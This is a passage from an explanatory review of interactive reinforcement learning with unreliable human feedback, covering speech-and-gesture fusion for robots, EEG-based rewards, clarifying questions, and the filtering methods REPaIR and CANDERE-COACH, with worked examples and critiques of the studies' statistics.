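| One recogniser also swapped up and down, so it was always wrong | Multiplication was faster than both, and the Cruz rule was not significantly different from Q-learning |
| As above, but both recognisers failed in 20% of cases | Multiplication was still faster than both |

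Adding a third recogniser that was right 60% of the time made learning faster still in the last test.

Advice helped even when one recogniser was always wrong. To see how this is possible, suppose the correct recogniser gives "right" a probability of 0.7 and each other direction 0.1, while the faulty one gives "left" 0.7 and each other direction 0.1. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and normalising the result gives "left" and "right" about 44% each, and "up" and "down" about 6% each. Choosing either "left" or "right" therefore gives the agent a 44% chance of being correct, compared with 25% if it guessed among all four directions. The Cruz rule gives equal and opposite advice like this a confidence of 0, which discards the information that "up" and "down" are unlikely.

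### Ten people teach a robot to make pancake batter

In the second test, a real robot arm had to fetch milk and flour and pour them into a bowl, without adding flowers or a roll. Success earned a reward of +100. Pouring in the wrong thing, or reaching for an object while already holding one, earned −100 and ended the attempt.

The seven keywords were "milk", "flour", "flower", "bowl", "roll", "shelf" and "pour". A speech recogniser trained on recordings from 13 people gave a probability for each keyword. A second recogniser classified one-second arm movements recorded by a depth camera. People pointed to objects and used a two-armed gesture for "pour".

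Trick and colleagues deliberately made the task confusing. "Flour" sounds like "flower" and "roll" like "bowl", and the flour stood close to the flowers, so the gestures for pointing to them were similar too.

Ten people each taught the robot twice, once with each rule, and half of them started with multiplication. They gave advice for 20 episodes, after which the robot continued learning alone. The researchers averaged 50 learning runs for each person and rule. For all ten people, the robot learned faster with multiplication than with Q-learning without advice. It also learned faster with multiplication than with the Cruz rule for six people, and at a similar speed for the other four.

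The recognisers' probabilities explain much of this difference. For the four people with similar results, one recogniser identified flour accurately and with high certainty, so both rules followed it. For one of the other six, the gesture recogniser rated the flower most likely, while the speech recogniser rated flour most likely but with less certainty. The Cruz rule followed the gesture and often failed, as in the flour example above. For another participant, the robot using the Cruz rule at first learned to finish the task only when the milk started on the table, not on the shelf.

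The advantage would probably be smaller with words and objects that are easier to tell apart. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Trick and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the comparison between the two rules, but their paired test cannot give a two-sided value that low with only ten pairs. They probably counted the repeated learning runs separately. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance in the robot's learning, but it does not show how much results would vary among new teachers.

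### When both channels make the same mistake

The independence assumption fails when one cause affects both recognisers at once. For example, the robot's arm may swing between the person and the camera while its motors drown out the person's voice. Similar words and nearby objects do not by themselves break the assumption, because the speech recogniser may confuse flour with flower on one occasion and the gesture recogniser may make the same mistake on another.

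Suppose such a disturbance makes both recognisers give "flower" a probability of 0.8 and "flour" 0.2. Multiplication raises the probability of "flower" to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and a third recogniser with the same fault would raise it to 98%. But a recogniser that only repeats the first one's error adds no evidence, so the probability should have stayed at 80%.

The grid-world test in which both recognisers sometimes failed shows that learning can still succeed despite some shared errors. It does not show how well the method works when failures are more common or when both recognisers repeatedly favour the same wrong action. Trick and colleagues planned to account for correlations in later work. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) describes a way to do this by extending a model of independent classifiers to include the correlations between them.

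Multiplying the probabilities can also go wrong when one recogniser is overconfident. If the speech recogniser assigns 0.999 to the wrong action and 0.001 to the right one, a gesture recogniser that assigns 0.9 to the right action raises its combined probability to only about 0.01. A designer therefore needs to check that when a recogniser reports a probability of 0.9 for an action, that action is the intended one about 90% of the time.

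Speech and gesture can also share an error that comes from the teacher. A teacher who confuses two ingredients may name and point to the wrong one. Both recognisers then interpret the instruction correctly, and their agreement makes the robot more certain about bad advice. Only information about the task, such as the reward or a veto, can reveal the mistake.

### Removing the "unknown" label forces a choice

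The pancake robot's speech recogniser originally had two further labels, "silence" and "unknown". Trick and colleagues removed them and rescaled the remaining probabilities before combining speech with gestures. This was a reasonable simplification for their experiment because they had told participants to use only the keywords, but in an ordinary kitchen the robot could treat almost any noise as an instruction.

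Suppose someone drops a pan and the speech recogniser gives these probabilities:

| | Original | After removing two labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 0.90 | removed |
| "Silence" | 0.05 | removed |
| "Pour" | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| The other six keywords together | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The probability that the person said "pour" has risen from 3% to 60%. If the gesture recogniser assigns equal probability to all seven actions, and all seven are possible, the robot has a 60% chance of pouring. Sampling offers little protection here, because the program no longer lets the robot do nothing or follow its own policy.

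The Cruz threshold does let the robot ignore unclear advice and act on its own. A designer could combine this with multiplication by keeping the two extra labels. In the example, the robot would follow its own policy with probability 0.95 and the spoken advice with probability 0.05, unless a gesture made the instruction clearer.

### Asking what the person meant

Trick and colleagues also suggested that a robot should ask for more information when the combined probabilities are too uncertain, to reduce the risk of catastrophic failures. They did not test this idea, but later work on robots that fetch objects shows how much asking can help.

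Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, gave a household robot instructions accompanied by pointing. The robot's program multiplied probabilities based on the words, the pointing direction and the region implied by words such as "this" and "that". It passed the five likeliest objects to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. If GPT-4o could not identify the right object, it asked the person one question. If the answer did not settle the matter, the robot took the likeliest object. The researchers tested 30 instructions at each of three levels of detail:

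| Example instruction | Correct without asking | Correct when the robot could ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% |
| All instructions | 36% | 53% |

Asking helped most when the instruction contained the least information. People who took the robot's place did much better, choosing correctly 86% of the time without a question and 98% with one. Part of the difference arose because GPT-4o repeatedly asked what the object was for, which often did not narrow down the choice. The experiment shows that a question can recover the meaning of an unclear instruction, but not how much faster a robot would learn as a result, because this robot was not learning a policy.

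Questions also take the person's time. *PACT* (2026) proposes a score that accounts for this by dividing the share of correct actions by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. In Oyama and colleagues' results, asking questions would improve this score overall only if the robot asked about fewer than half of the instructions. For "Bring me that", the score would improve even if the robot asked every time.

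*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) also multiplies evidence from language and pointing, and its robot makes the same trade-off before each question. It compares the expected value of acting at once with the expected value of asking one yes-or-no question first, minus a penalty for asking. If fetching the right object in the flour example is worth 1, acting on the more likely label is worth 0.55. Asking a question that identifies the right object is worth 1 minus the penalty, so the robot should ask if the penalty is below 0.45.

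That calculation, like the MIGU method, assumes the answer is correct. If the robot misreads "yes" as "no", or the reverse, 20% of the time, its choice after the question is right only 80% of the time. The question is then worth asking only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.25. In 100 real scenarios, Lu and colleagues' system identified what people were referring to better than every method it was compared with.

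The wording of the robot's question matters as well. "Did you say flour?" would be useless if the person can't hear whether the robot means "flour" or "flower", but "Is it the one on the left?" avoids the confusion. The MIGU robot asks about features that divide the remaining candidates, such as colour, size and position. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) proposes choosing questions that are easy to answer as well as informative, because hard ones can lead to wrong or uncertain answers and then to more questions.

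A robot can also ask whether a person's advice is right, rather than what the person meant. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 20 people who taught a robot to sort objects into two boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which the robot could measure but the people could not see. They gave their advice on a touchscreen, so speech recognition was not a factor. After the first few episodes, the robot increasingly questioned advice that contradicted what it had learned and suggested an alternative. Only eight people accepted all of its suggestions. Six rejected more than 60% of them, including one who rejected every suggestion. Some participants wanted the robot to explain its reasons.

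## A robot arm that can misread both the gesture and the verdict

The table-cleaning and pancake robots received the same instruction through two channels, so one channel could make up for errors in the other. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020), the two channels carried different information. A person gestured to tell a robot arm which way to move, and the robot then read the person's verdict on the move from their brain activity. Misreading the verdict gives the robot the wrong reward, while misreading the gesture attaches the reward to the wrong situation, so the robot can learn something false even when it reads the verdict correctly.

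### From a gesture to a brain signal

A Leap Motion, a small infrared hand tracker, turned each gesture into four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how far the hand was closed. The robot arm could move left, right, forward or up. It received the raw numbers instead of a label such as "left", and had to learn which action went with which gesture.

The verdict came from an error-related potential, a brief change in brain activity when someone notices a mistake. An electroencephalogram (EEG) can detect it through electrodes on the scalp, so the person doesn't need to say or press anything. The researchers first had each person watch 480 correct and 60 wrong moves, all programmed in advance, and trained a decoder to tell the person's brain responses to the two kinds apart.

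While the robot was learning, the decoder checked two overlapping stretches of EEG after each move. The robot received +1 if neither contained an error signal and −0.25 if at least one did.

### How one verdict changes the next choice

The robot learned with a contextual bandit, a form of reinforcement learning. In each trial, it observed a gesture, took one action and received one reward, and its action did not affect which gesture came next. Errors therefore could not lead it to repeat a loop of actions to collect reward, as they could with a navigating robot.

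The algorithm, LinUCB, predicts the reward of each action from the four gesture numbers. It adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried with similar gestures, then picks the action with the highest score:

score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty

Kim and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose that the person makes a perfect "left" gesture, which the tracker records as [−1, 0, 0, 0]. Every action starts with a predicted reward of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, so the robot picks at random and moves right. For a gesture it has seen n times with that action, the predicted reward is the sum of the rewards divided by n + 1, and the uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1). The scores for the next "left" gesture are:

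| Action | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, if the decoder missed the error signal (+1) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Right, if the decoder detected it (−0.25) | −0.13 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Any untried action | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After a missed error signal, the robot moves right again. After a detected one, it tries something else.

The missed error also affects the opposite gesture. A perfect "right" gesture is [1, 0, 0, 0], and because the prediction is linear, the predicted reward for moving right in response to it is now −0.50. The score of this correct action falls to 0.21, so the robot will try the other actions first.

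The robot can recover fairly quickly. If it repeats the wrong move and the decoder detects the error this time, the score for moving right falls from 1.21 to 0.83, below the score of an untried action. Early on, a false alarm, where the decoder reports an error signal after a correct move, can likewise make the robot avoid the correct action. But after four correct rewards, one false alarm leaves that action with a score of 1.03, so the robot keeps choosing it.

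### Why "nothing detected" earns a reward

An error-related potential indicates disapproval, and this system had no separate signal for approval. The decoder classified every move as "error signal" or "no error signal", and the robot treated the second as praise. The robot could therefore receive +1 because the person looked away, an electrode was loose or the brain response was weak. This resembles reading a game player's silence as approval, except that here the person may have disapproved and the decoder missed it.

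Kim, Kirchner and colleagues had explained this choice in an earlier paper, *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017). They argued that correct moves are more common than wrong ones, so a robot with little data should learn mainly from its successes. The double check makes a reward more trustworthy. If two independent checks each missed 30% of error signals, both would miss only 9%, though the false alarm rate would rise from 10% to 19%. The actual windows were 0.7 seconds long and overlapped by 0.6 seconds, so their errors were far from independent and the benefit was probably smaller.

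With rewards of +1 and −0.25, a wrong action earns a positive reward on average whenever the decoder misses more than one error signal in five. In the 2020 experiment it missed more than that. As with the Pioneer, the correct action can still earn more. If m is the share of wrong actions the decoder misses and f is the share of correct actions that set off a false alarm, the averages are:

wrong action: 1.25 × m − 0.25

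correct action: 1 − 1.25 × f

The correct action has the higher average as long as m + f is below 1. But with 90 trials spread over four gestures, the averages have little time to stabilise.

### Eight combinations of errors

Kim and colleagues listed what can happen when the person asks the robot to move left:

| Case | Recorded gesture | Robot moves | Error signal detected | Reward | Effect on the robot's learning |
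|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | No | +1 | Correct |
| 2 | Left | Left | Yes | −0.25 | Wrong: false alarm |
| 3 | Left | Right | No | +1 | Wrong: missed error signal |
| 4 | Left | Right | Yes | −0.25 | Correct |
| 5 | Right | Left | No | +1 | Wrong: gesture error |
| 6 | Right | Left | Yes | −0.25 | Correct: two errors cancel |
| 7 | Right | Right | No | +1 | Correct: two errors cancel |
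| 8 | Right | Right | Yes | −0.25 | Wrong: gesture error |

In case 8, the tracker records "left" as "right" and the robot moves right. The person notices the mistake and the decoder detects the error signal, so the verdict is accurate. But the robot stores the penalty under the gesture it recorded, and becomes less likely to move right when the person actually asks for "right". In case 5, the tracker makes the same error, but the robot happens to move left, as the person wanted. The reward then teaches it to move left in response to a "right" gesture.

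In case 7, the robot again misreads the gesture and moves right, but the decoder misses the error signal. The robot therefore receives +1 for moving right after recording the gesture as "right". That pairing is correct, so the two errors cancel in what the robot learns, even though the person saw it move the wrong way.

With more than two directions, a gesture error can also have no effect on whether the robot learns the right lesson. In one run of 120 trials, six of the nine gesture errors followed case 8 and did harm, and two followed case 7 and cancelled out. In the ninth, the tracker recorded "up" as "forward" and the robot moved right, which was wrong for both gestures, so the penalty was correct.

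### What happened in 37 runs

Eight people took part. In 20 runs, the robot started with brief pre-training, which consisted of fewer than four practice trials with perfect verdicts. In the other 17 it started with no knowledge. Most runs had 90 trials, and after about 30 the person added the "up" gesture to the other three. The researchers filmed the gestures and later compared them with the tracker's records. These are the average rates, judged by the gestures people actually made:

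| | No pre-training | Brief pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 31.8% | 12.6% |
| Verdict errors | 23.1% | 12.8% |
| Gesture errors | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Share of wrong actions with a missed error signal | 37.3% | 28.8% |
| Share of correct actions with a false alarm | 13.6% | 10.5% |

The robot learned the gestures in both conditions, except in one run without pre-training, where the decoder rarely detected the person's error signals. The researchers always did the pre-trained runs first to spare people the frustration of watching many mistakes at the start. People may have been more tired in the later runs, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

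Overall accuracy makes the decoder look better than it was. A 2026 review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, lists 87.2% for this work, which matches the pre-trained runs. But a decoder that never reported an error would have scored 87.4%, because only 12.6% of the actions were wrong. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of wrong actions detected and the share of correct actions not flagged as errors. The rates in the table give a balanced accuracy of about 80% with pre-training and 75% without.

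Most gesture errors happened because a hand was out of the tracker's range or the tracker misjudged its position. Some people also changed their gestures without noticing. For example, they began to close their hand at the end of a "right" gesture, which made it look more like "forward".

Gesture errors added surprisingly little to the overall share of false lessons. Kim and colleagues also checked each verdict against the recorded gesture to measure how often the robot learned something false. The rate was 23.9% without pre-training and 13.1% with it, barely above the verdict error rates of 23.1% and 12.8%. In the pre-trained runs, gesture errors turned an accurate verdict into a false lesson in roughly 2.6% of trials, but cancelled a missed error signal in roughly 2.2%. Gesture errors were still harmful, because without them the robot would probably have made the right move and earned an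 ordinary reward in most of these trials.

The clearest harm from gesture errors was the wrong actions they caused immediately. In the pre-trained runs, the robot chose the wrong action for the recorded gesture in 7.8% of trials, but for the person's real gesture in 12.6%. This helps explain why gesture errors and wrong actions rose together in these runs (a correlation of 0.80) but not in the runs without pre-training (−0.09). Kim and colleagues concluded that gesture errors affect learning only through their interaction with verdict errors. However, a gesture error usually produces a wrong action by itself. Once the robot makes few other mistakes, gesture errors cause a large share of its wrong actions, so the correlation would be strong even if they had no effect on learning.

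### Do missed error signals cause poor learning?

The number of wrong actions correlated more strongly with missed error signals (0.93 without pre-training, 0.72 with it) than with false alarms (−0.17 and 0.45). Kim and colleagues concluded that missed error signals are the more serious kind of verdict error.

There is good reason to expect this, because a missed error rewards a wrong pairing. But the correlation would be high even if missed errors did no harm, because the decoder can only miss an error signal when the robot has made a mistake. If it always missed 30% of these signals, a run with 10 wrong actions would contain 3 missed errors and a run with 40 would contain 12. Missed errors would rise with wrong actions even though the decoder was equally good in both runs.

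In the pre-trained runs, the number of errors the decoder caught also correlated with wrong actions, and more strongly (0.93) than the number it missed (0.72). Yet correctly detecting a mistake is very unlikely to have made the robot learn worse.

The miss rate is a fairer measure because it divides the missed errors by the number of wrong actions. Its correlation with wrong actions was 0.71 without pre-training. With pre-training it was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, and the false alarm rate had a stronger correlation, at 0.58. The evidence that missed errors matter most therefore comes mainly from the runs without pre-training, and the one run with extremely poor detection and learning may have strengthened it.

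Cause and effect could also run the other way, with poor learning making errors harder to detect. Kim and colleagues suggest that a person who has seen the robot make the same mistake several times may come to expect it, which could change the brain response. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the decoder's output with correct verdicts, then remove or reverse a fixed share of them at random.

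People chose their gestures freely, which adds another source of variation. Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner note in *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals*, a companion paper about the same eight people, that some mostly used two gestures. Those people gave the robot less to learn, but also less practice with the remaining gestures.

### Earlier results with a better decoder

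The 2017 study used three gestures and the same two-window check, but a detected error signal gave a reward of 0 instead of −0.25. The robot also had more pre-training, with three practice examples of each gesture. Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught the real one:

| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the decoder | 91% | 90% |
| Error signals detected | 95% | 87% |
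| Correct actions without a false alarm | 86% | 93% |
| Average number of wrong actions | 9.6 of 90 | 4.9 of 60 |

With the real arm, people whose error signals the decoder detected more reliably saw fewer wrong actions (a correlation of −0.90). Because this correlation uses detection rates, it avoids the counting problem in the 2020 results. But it depends on two people. The decoder missed three error signals from each of them, and their robots made six and seven mistakes. It detected every error signal from the other five people, whose robots made four or five mistakes each. A difference of two or three mistakes in 60 trials is small, and a robot that makes more mistakes also gives the decoder more chances to miss one.

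The simulated arm showed no such correlation. One person's decoder raised false alarms on 27% of correct actions but missed no errors, and the robot made only six mistakes. Another person's decoder raised false alarms on 21% of correct actions and missed 11% of error signals, and the robot made 19 mistakes. Kim and colleagues concluded that learning suffers most when both kinds of error are common, and that false alarms alone do little damage. One case cannot establish this, but the conclusion fits how the algorithm works, because a reward of 0 weakens a correct pairing slightly without making any other pairing look better.

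The 2017 robot, which had the better decoder, took wrong actions slightly less often (8–11%) than the 2020 robot did in its pre-trained runs (12.6%). But the 2020 robot also had an extra gesture to learn and less pre-training, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the decoder.

### Brain-signal rewards that reflect doubt

The reward in the arm experiments jumped from +1 to −0.25 however unsure the decoder was. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used a graded reward instead. If the decoder gives a probability p that the person noticed an error, the reward is:

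0.5 − p

An undecided decoder (p = 0.5) then adds nothing, while a confident "no error" adds up to 0.5. The researchers multiplied this by a weight and added it to the task's reward. They trained a simulated arm to carry an object past obstacles, using recordings from twelve people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. This is how often the arm succeeded:

| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate |
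|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Giving the brain signal a moderate weight helped, but the highest weight did worse than using no brain signal. The arm had the fewest collisions at the highest weight, and the researchers think that amplified decoding errors made it too cautious. The results varied so much between runs that the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

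Suzie Kim's related thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), suggests the opposite about weighting, since the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. It used a reward of 1 − p with recordings from the same earlier experiment, and most of the decoders were 70–90% accurate. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 0% for an arm with only sparse task rewards and 54% for one with a detailed hand-written reward.

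The two formulas differ by a constant 0.5 on every step. With 1 − p, the robot gets a positive reward even when the decoder's output is inconclusive, so "nothing detected" counts as approval again. In a task that ends when the robot succeeds, this constant would reward the robot for delaying. The thesis also used shorter training, and its arm almost never succeeded without the brain signal, so the formula may not explain the different result.

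In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) directly changed how often the decoder was wrong, which neither of the previous two experiments did. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks slow changes in blood flow in the brain, to record 21 people who either watched a simulated robot pick up and place a cube or steered the robot themselves. A decoder labelled each of the robot's actions as optimal or not, and the researchers then flipped a set share of the labels at random.

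The benefit depended on how the researchers used the label. When they used it to adjust the values of actions directly, the robot learned clearly faster than without it, but this gain shrank as they flipped more labels. When they added it to the reward, it helped little or not at all even before they flipped any labels, so flipping them made almost no difference. A robot that seems unaffected by decoding errors may therefore be learning little from the decoder.

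Flipping half of the labels should remove all the information from a two-way decoder. With half flipped, performance for people who only watched the robot fell to about the level of a less accurate three-way decoder, which still beat the baseline in most conditions. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the adjustment rather than from the brain signal. Each learning curve averaged only five runs. The decoder learned to predict whether an action was close to optimal, which may differ from what the person thought of it.

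## Agents that learn how far to trust their feedback

In the brain-signal experiments, the researchers chose in advance how much weight the robot should give to the decoder. The designer of Advise also fixes a value in advance, C, which is the assumed share of correct labels. A designer rarely knows the right value, and it may differ from one situation to the next. An agent can instead estimate the reliability of feedback as it learns, but it then needs something to check the feedback against. REPaIR uses the reward that the agent later receives from the task, while CANDERE-COACH uses the pattern in the other feedback labels, so the two methods catch different errors.

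### Checking feedback against the task's reward

In 2020, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, introduced REPaIR for feedback that is right in some situations and wrong in others. For example, a camera may lose sight of distant objects, or a person who doesn't know how far a robot's joints can bend may praise a move towards an impossible position. REPaIR works like this:

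1. During an episode, the agent records each state, action and feedback label.
2. At the end, it adds up the task's rewards. For each recorded combination, it stores this total if it is the highest so far.
3. It rescales the stored totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result x.
4. Its trust in the label is x if the label was "good" and 1 − x if it was "bad".
5. It keeps labels with high trust, reverses labels with very low trust and discards the rest.

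REPaIR stores the best total because a good action can occur in an episode that later goes wrong. If an episode ended well, none of its actions can have been disastrous.

The researchers tested REPaIR on a simulated sorting task. The agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. Ending it correctly earned +100, ending it too early or with the wrong numbers earned −10, and every other step earned −1. If the stored totals range from −106 to 94, and the best episode that included a certain action earned 74, then x is 180/200 = 0.9. The agent's trust is therefore 0.9 for a "good" label and 0.1 for a "bad" one.

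When the researchers combined REPaIR with Policy Shaping, which uses the Advise formula, they set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.35. These thresholds have the following effects:

| x | "Good" becomes | "Bad" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | good | good |
| Between 0.65 and 0.95 | good | discarded |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | good | bad |
| Between 0.05 and 0.35 | discarded | bad |
| 0.05 or less | bad | bad |

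At both ends of the scale, the task's reward determines the label, whatever the teacher said. This makes the agent hard to mislead, but it can replace correct feedback with a wrong label. Suppose the agent puts a fifth object in the first bin, takes it out again and then finishes correctly. It earns 92 instead of 94, so x is 0.99 for the wasted move. If the teacher rightly called that move "bad", REPaIR changes the label to "good".

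REPaIR also treats a person's preferences as errors when they conflict with the task's reward. In the earlier vase example, the task gave a higher reward for the risky short route, so REPaIR would change the person's "bad" for that route to "good".

### What happens when most feedback is wrong

The simulated teacher gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of states and wrong feedback in the others, so an error recurred whenever the agent returned to the same state. The researchers added REPaIR to Policy Shaping and to two versions of TAMER. TAMER-P sometimes takes the action with the best predicted feedback, while TAMER-W adds each action's predicted feedback to its value when choosing what to do.

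Each method has a setting for how far to trust feedback. With REPaIR, the researchers always set it to 0.8. Without REPaIR, they tried ten values. The table shows how many of those ten did significantly worse or better than the version with REPaIR:

| States with correct feedback | Policy Shaping | TAMER-P | TAMER-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 worse, 4 better | 7 worse, 2 better | 7 worse, 2 better |
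| 20% | 6 worse, 0 better | 7 worse, 2 better | 7 worse, 1 better |
| 40% | 10 worse, 0 better | 8 worse, 0 better | 10 worse, 0 better |
| 60% | 5 worse, 3 better | 0 worse, 4 better | 3 worse, 4 better |
| 80% | 5 worse, 2 better | 0 worse, 4 better | 3 worse, 3 better |
| 100% | 6 worse, 3 better | 3 worse, 5 better | 1 worse, 6 better |

REPaIR had the largest advantage over agents with fixed trust settings when feedback was wrong in most states, because many of the fixed settings then gave it too much weight. But when feedback was correct in 40% of states or fewer, none of the three methods combined with REPaIR beat ordinary Q-learning, which does not use feedback. Policy Shaping and TAMER-W with REPaIR beat Q-learning once 60% of states had correct feedback, and TAMER-P with REPaIR did so at 80%.

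When every label was wrong, four of the Policy Shaping settings beat REPaIR. They probably had C below 0.5, which reverses every label and so makes all of them correct.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR matched or improved on most trust settings in 16 of the 18 cases in the table. This count includes ties; with TAMER-P at 60% and 80%, for example, REPaIR beat none of the ten settings and lost to four. Its main advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know how reliable the feedback is. However, the designer still needs to tune the two thresholds for each task and learning method.

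### A cup hidden by the robot's own arm

The researchers also tested REPaIR on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The gripper moved over a 4 × 4 grid above a table. An object detector gave the feedback instead of a person, reporting "good" when the gripper moved closer to the cup and "bad" otherwise. The arm completely hid the cup from the camera in 25% of positions and partly hid it in another 12.5%. In these positions, the detector could report "bad" for a good move because it couldn't detect the cup.

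The robot had a reliable task reward, because its gripper closed fully only if it had missed the cup. Over 40 episodes, it scored 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with C fixed at 0.8 and 1,027 with C fixed at 0.2. These are averages of only five runs, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The experiment shows that a robot can learn with REPaIR and a real, faulty detector, but it does not show that REPaIR works better than a sensible fixed level of trust.

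### Feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

Many agents have no task reward to check feedback against. COACH, which *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced, learns from the person's feedback alone. It treats this feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

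V(s) is the average value of what the agent currently does in state s. Suppose one action is worth 0.8 and another 0.4. If the agent chooses each half the time, V is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Once it chooses the better action 90% of the time, V is 0.76 and the advantages are +0.04 and −0.36. People's praise for a good action also tends to fade as the agent chooses it more often.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they were. In COACH, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) puts it, the human replaces the critic. After each piece of feedback f, the agent adjusts its policy π:

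change in policy = learning rate × f × gradient of log π(a|s)

The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The agent becomes more likely to repeat the action if f is +1 and less likely if f is −1.

COACH also has to allow for the trainer's reaction time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which introduced a neural-network version called Deep COACH, reports that the original system assumed a 0.2-second delay, while just over a second worked in the later experiments. A speech recogniser would add further delay.

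*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage. A misread label breaks this condition, and the agent can't detect the mistake because it receives no task reward.

### Using small losses to find clean labels

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, added a filter to Deep COACH. The filter relies on a classifier, a small neural network that looks at a state and an action and predicts whether the teacher would say "good" or "bad". The researchers first train it on a few examples that they know are correct. The agent then collects feedback and learns from it in batches:

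1. For every label in the batch, the program calculates a loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to that label. If the classifier is 90% sure of "good", the loss is 0.11 for a "good" label and 2.30 for a "bad" one.
2. The program keeps the labels with the smallest losses. If it assumes that 30% of labels are wrong, it keeps 70%.
3. It reverses the labels with the largest losses and drops the rest.
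4. It trains both the policy and the classifier on the kept and reversed labels.

A small loss suggests a clean label because neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the teacher usually praises a certain move, an occasional "bad" for that move tends to produce a larger loss.

*CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024), a thesis on the same method, gives the rule for how many labels to reverse. With an assumed error rate of 30% and the setting used in these experiments, the program keeps 70 of every 100 labels, reverses 18 and drops 12, regardless of how many are wrong. If only 10 of the 100 are wrong, at least 8 of the 18 it reverses were correct.

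### How much noise the filter could handle

Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart
- Door Key, where it finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal
- Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft

A scripted teacher said "good" when the agent chose the best action and "bad" otherwise. The researchers then reversed each label with a fixed probability. They compared the filter with ordinary Deep COACH and with a version that also learned from the same clean examples, running each ten times.

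In Cart Pole, ordinary Deep COACH could learn slowly with unlimited feedback, even when 40% of the labels were wrong. With only 1,000 labels, the errors made learning unstable, and the agent lost some of what it had learned. The filter is therefore most useful when feedback is scarce, as it usually is with human teachers.

With 30% of labels wrong, CANDERE-COACH beat both alternatives on all three tasks. With 40% wrong, it still had the best average scores, but learning in Cart Pole was unstable. In Lunar Lander, where a score of 200 counts as success, the agent reached that score with 20% of labels wrong but finished below it with 40% wrong.

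The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows how many clean examples each version had when it beat the alternatives, or when it failed to:

| Task and error rate | Fixed classifier, no reversing | Classifier keeps learning, no reversing | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 30% | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Cart Pole, 40% | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Door Key, 30% | failed with 12 | 12 | 12 |
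| Door Key, 40% | failed with 12 | failed with 12 | 12 |
| Lunar Lander, 30% | failed with 150 | failed with 150 | 150 |
| Lunar Lander, 40% | failed with 150 | failed with 150 | 150 |

Each clean example gives the best action in one state, and the program labels every other action there "bad".

A fixed classifier becomes less accurate as the agent reaches new states. In Cart Pole, with 25 clean examples and 30% of labels wrong, only about 70% of the labels that passed the fixed filter were correct, about the same share as before filtering. When the classifier kept learning, this share rose to about 95%. But continued learning can also make results worse, because the classifier may learn from errors it has let through. In Lunar Lander with 30% of labels wrong, the version that kept learning without reversing labels did worse than Deep COACH with no filter.

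The method depends heavily on its clean examples. When the researchers added errors to these as well, the full method still did well in Cart Pole at error rates of 10% and 20%, but at 30% it no longer beat Deep COACH. A person using this method to teach a robot by voice might first have to give some feedback through buttons, so that the speech recogniser could not corrupt the clean examples.

The designer also has to know the error rate. Li tried to estimate it by counting contradictory labels in similar states. With 5,000 labels, the average estimates were within about 4 percentage points of the true rate. With 500, the method estimated a 40% error rate as 28%. The agent had just 1,000 labels in the main Cart Pole experiments, so a reliable estimate could take more feedback than the task itself.

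### Why repeated mistakes look like clean labels

In these experiments, every label had the same chance of being wrong, but a speech recogniser may repeatedly make the same mistake. Suppose a person teaches a kitchen robot with the words "safe" and "unsafe", and the recogniser keeps missing the first syllable of "unsafe". Whenever the robot reaches over a hot hob, the person says "unsafe" and the robot receives "safe".

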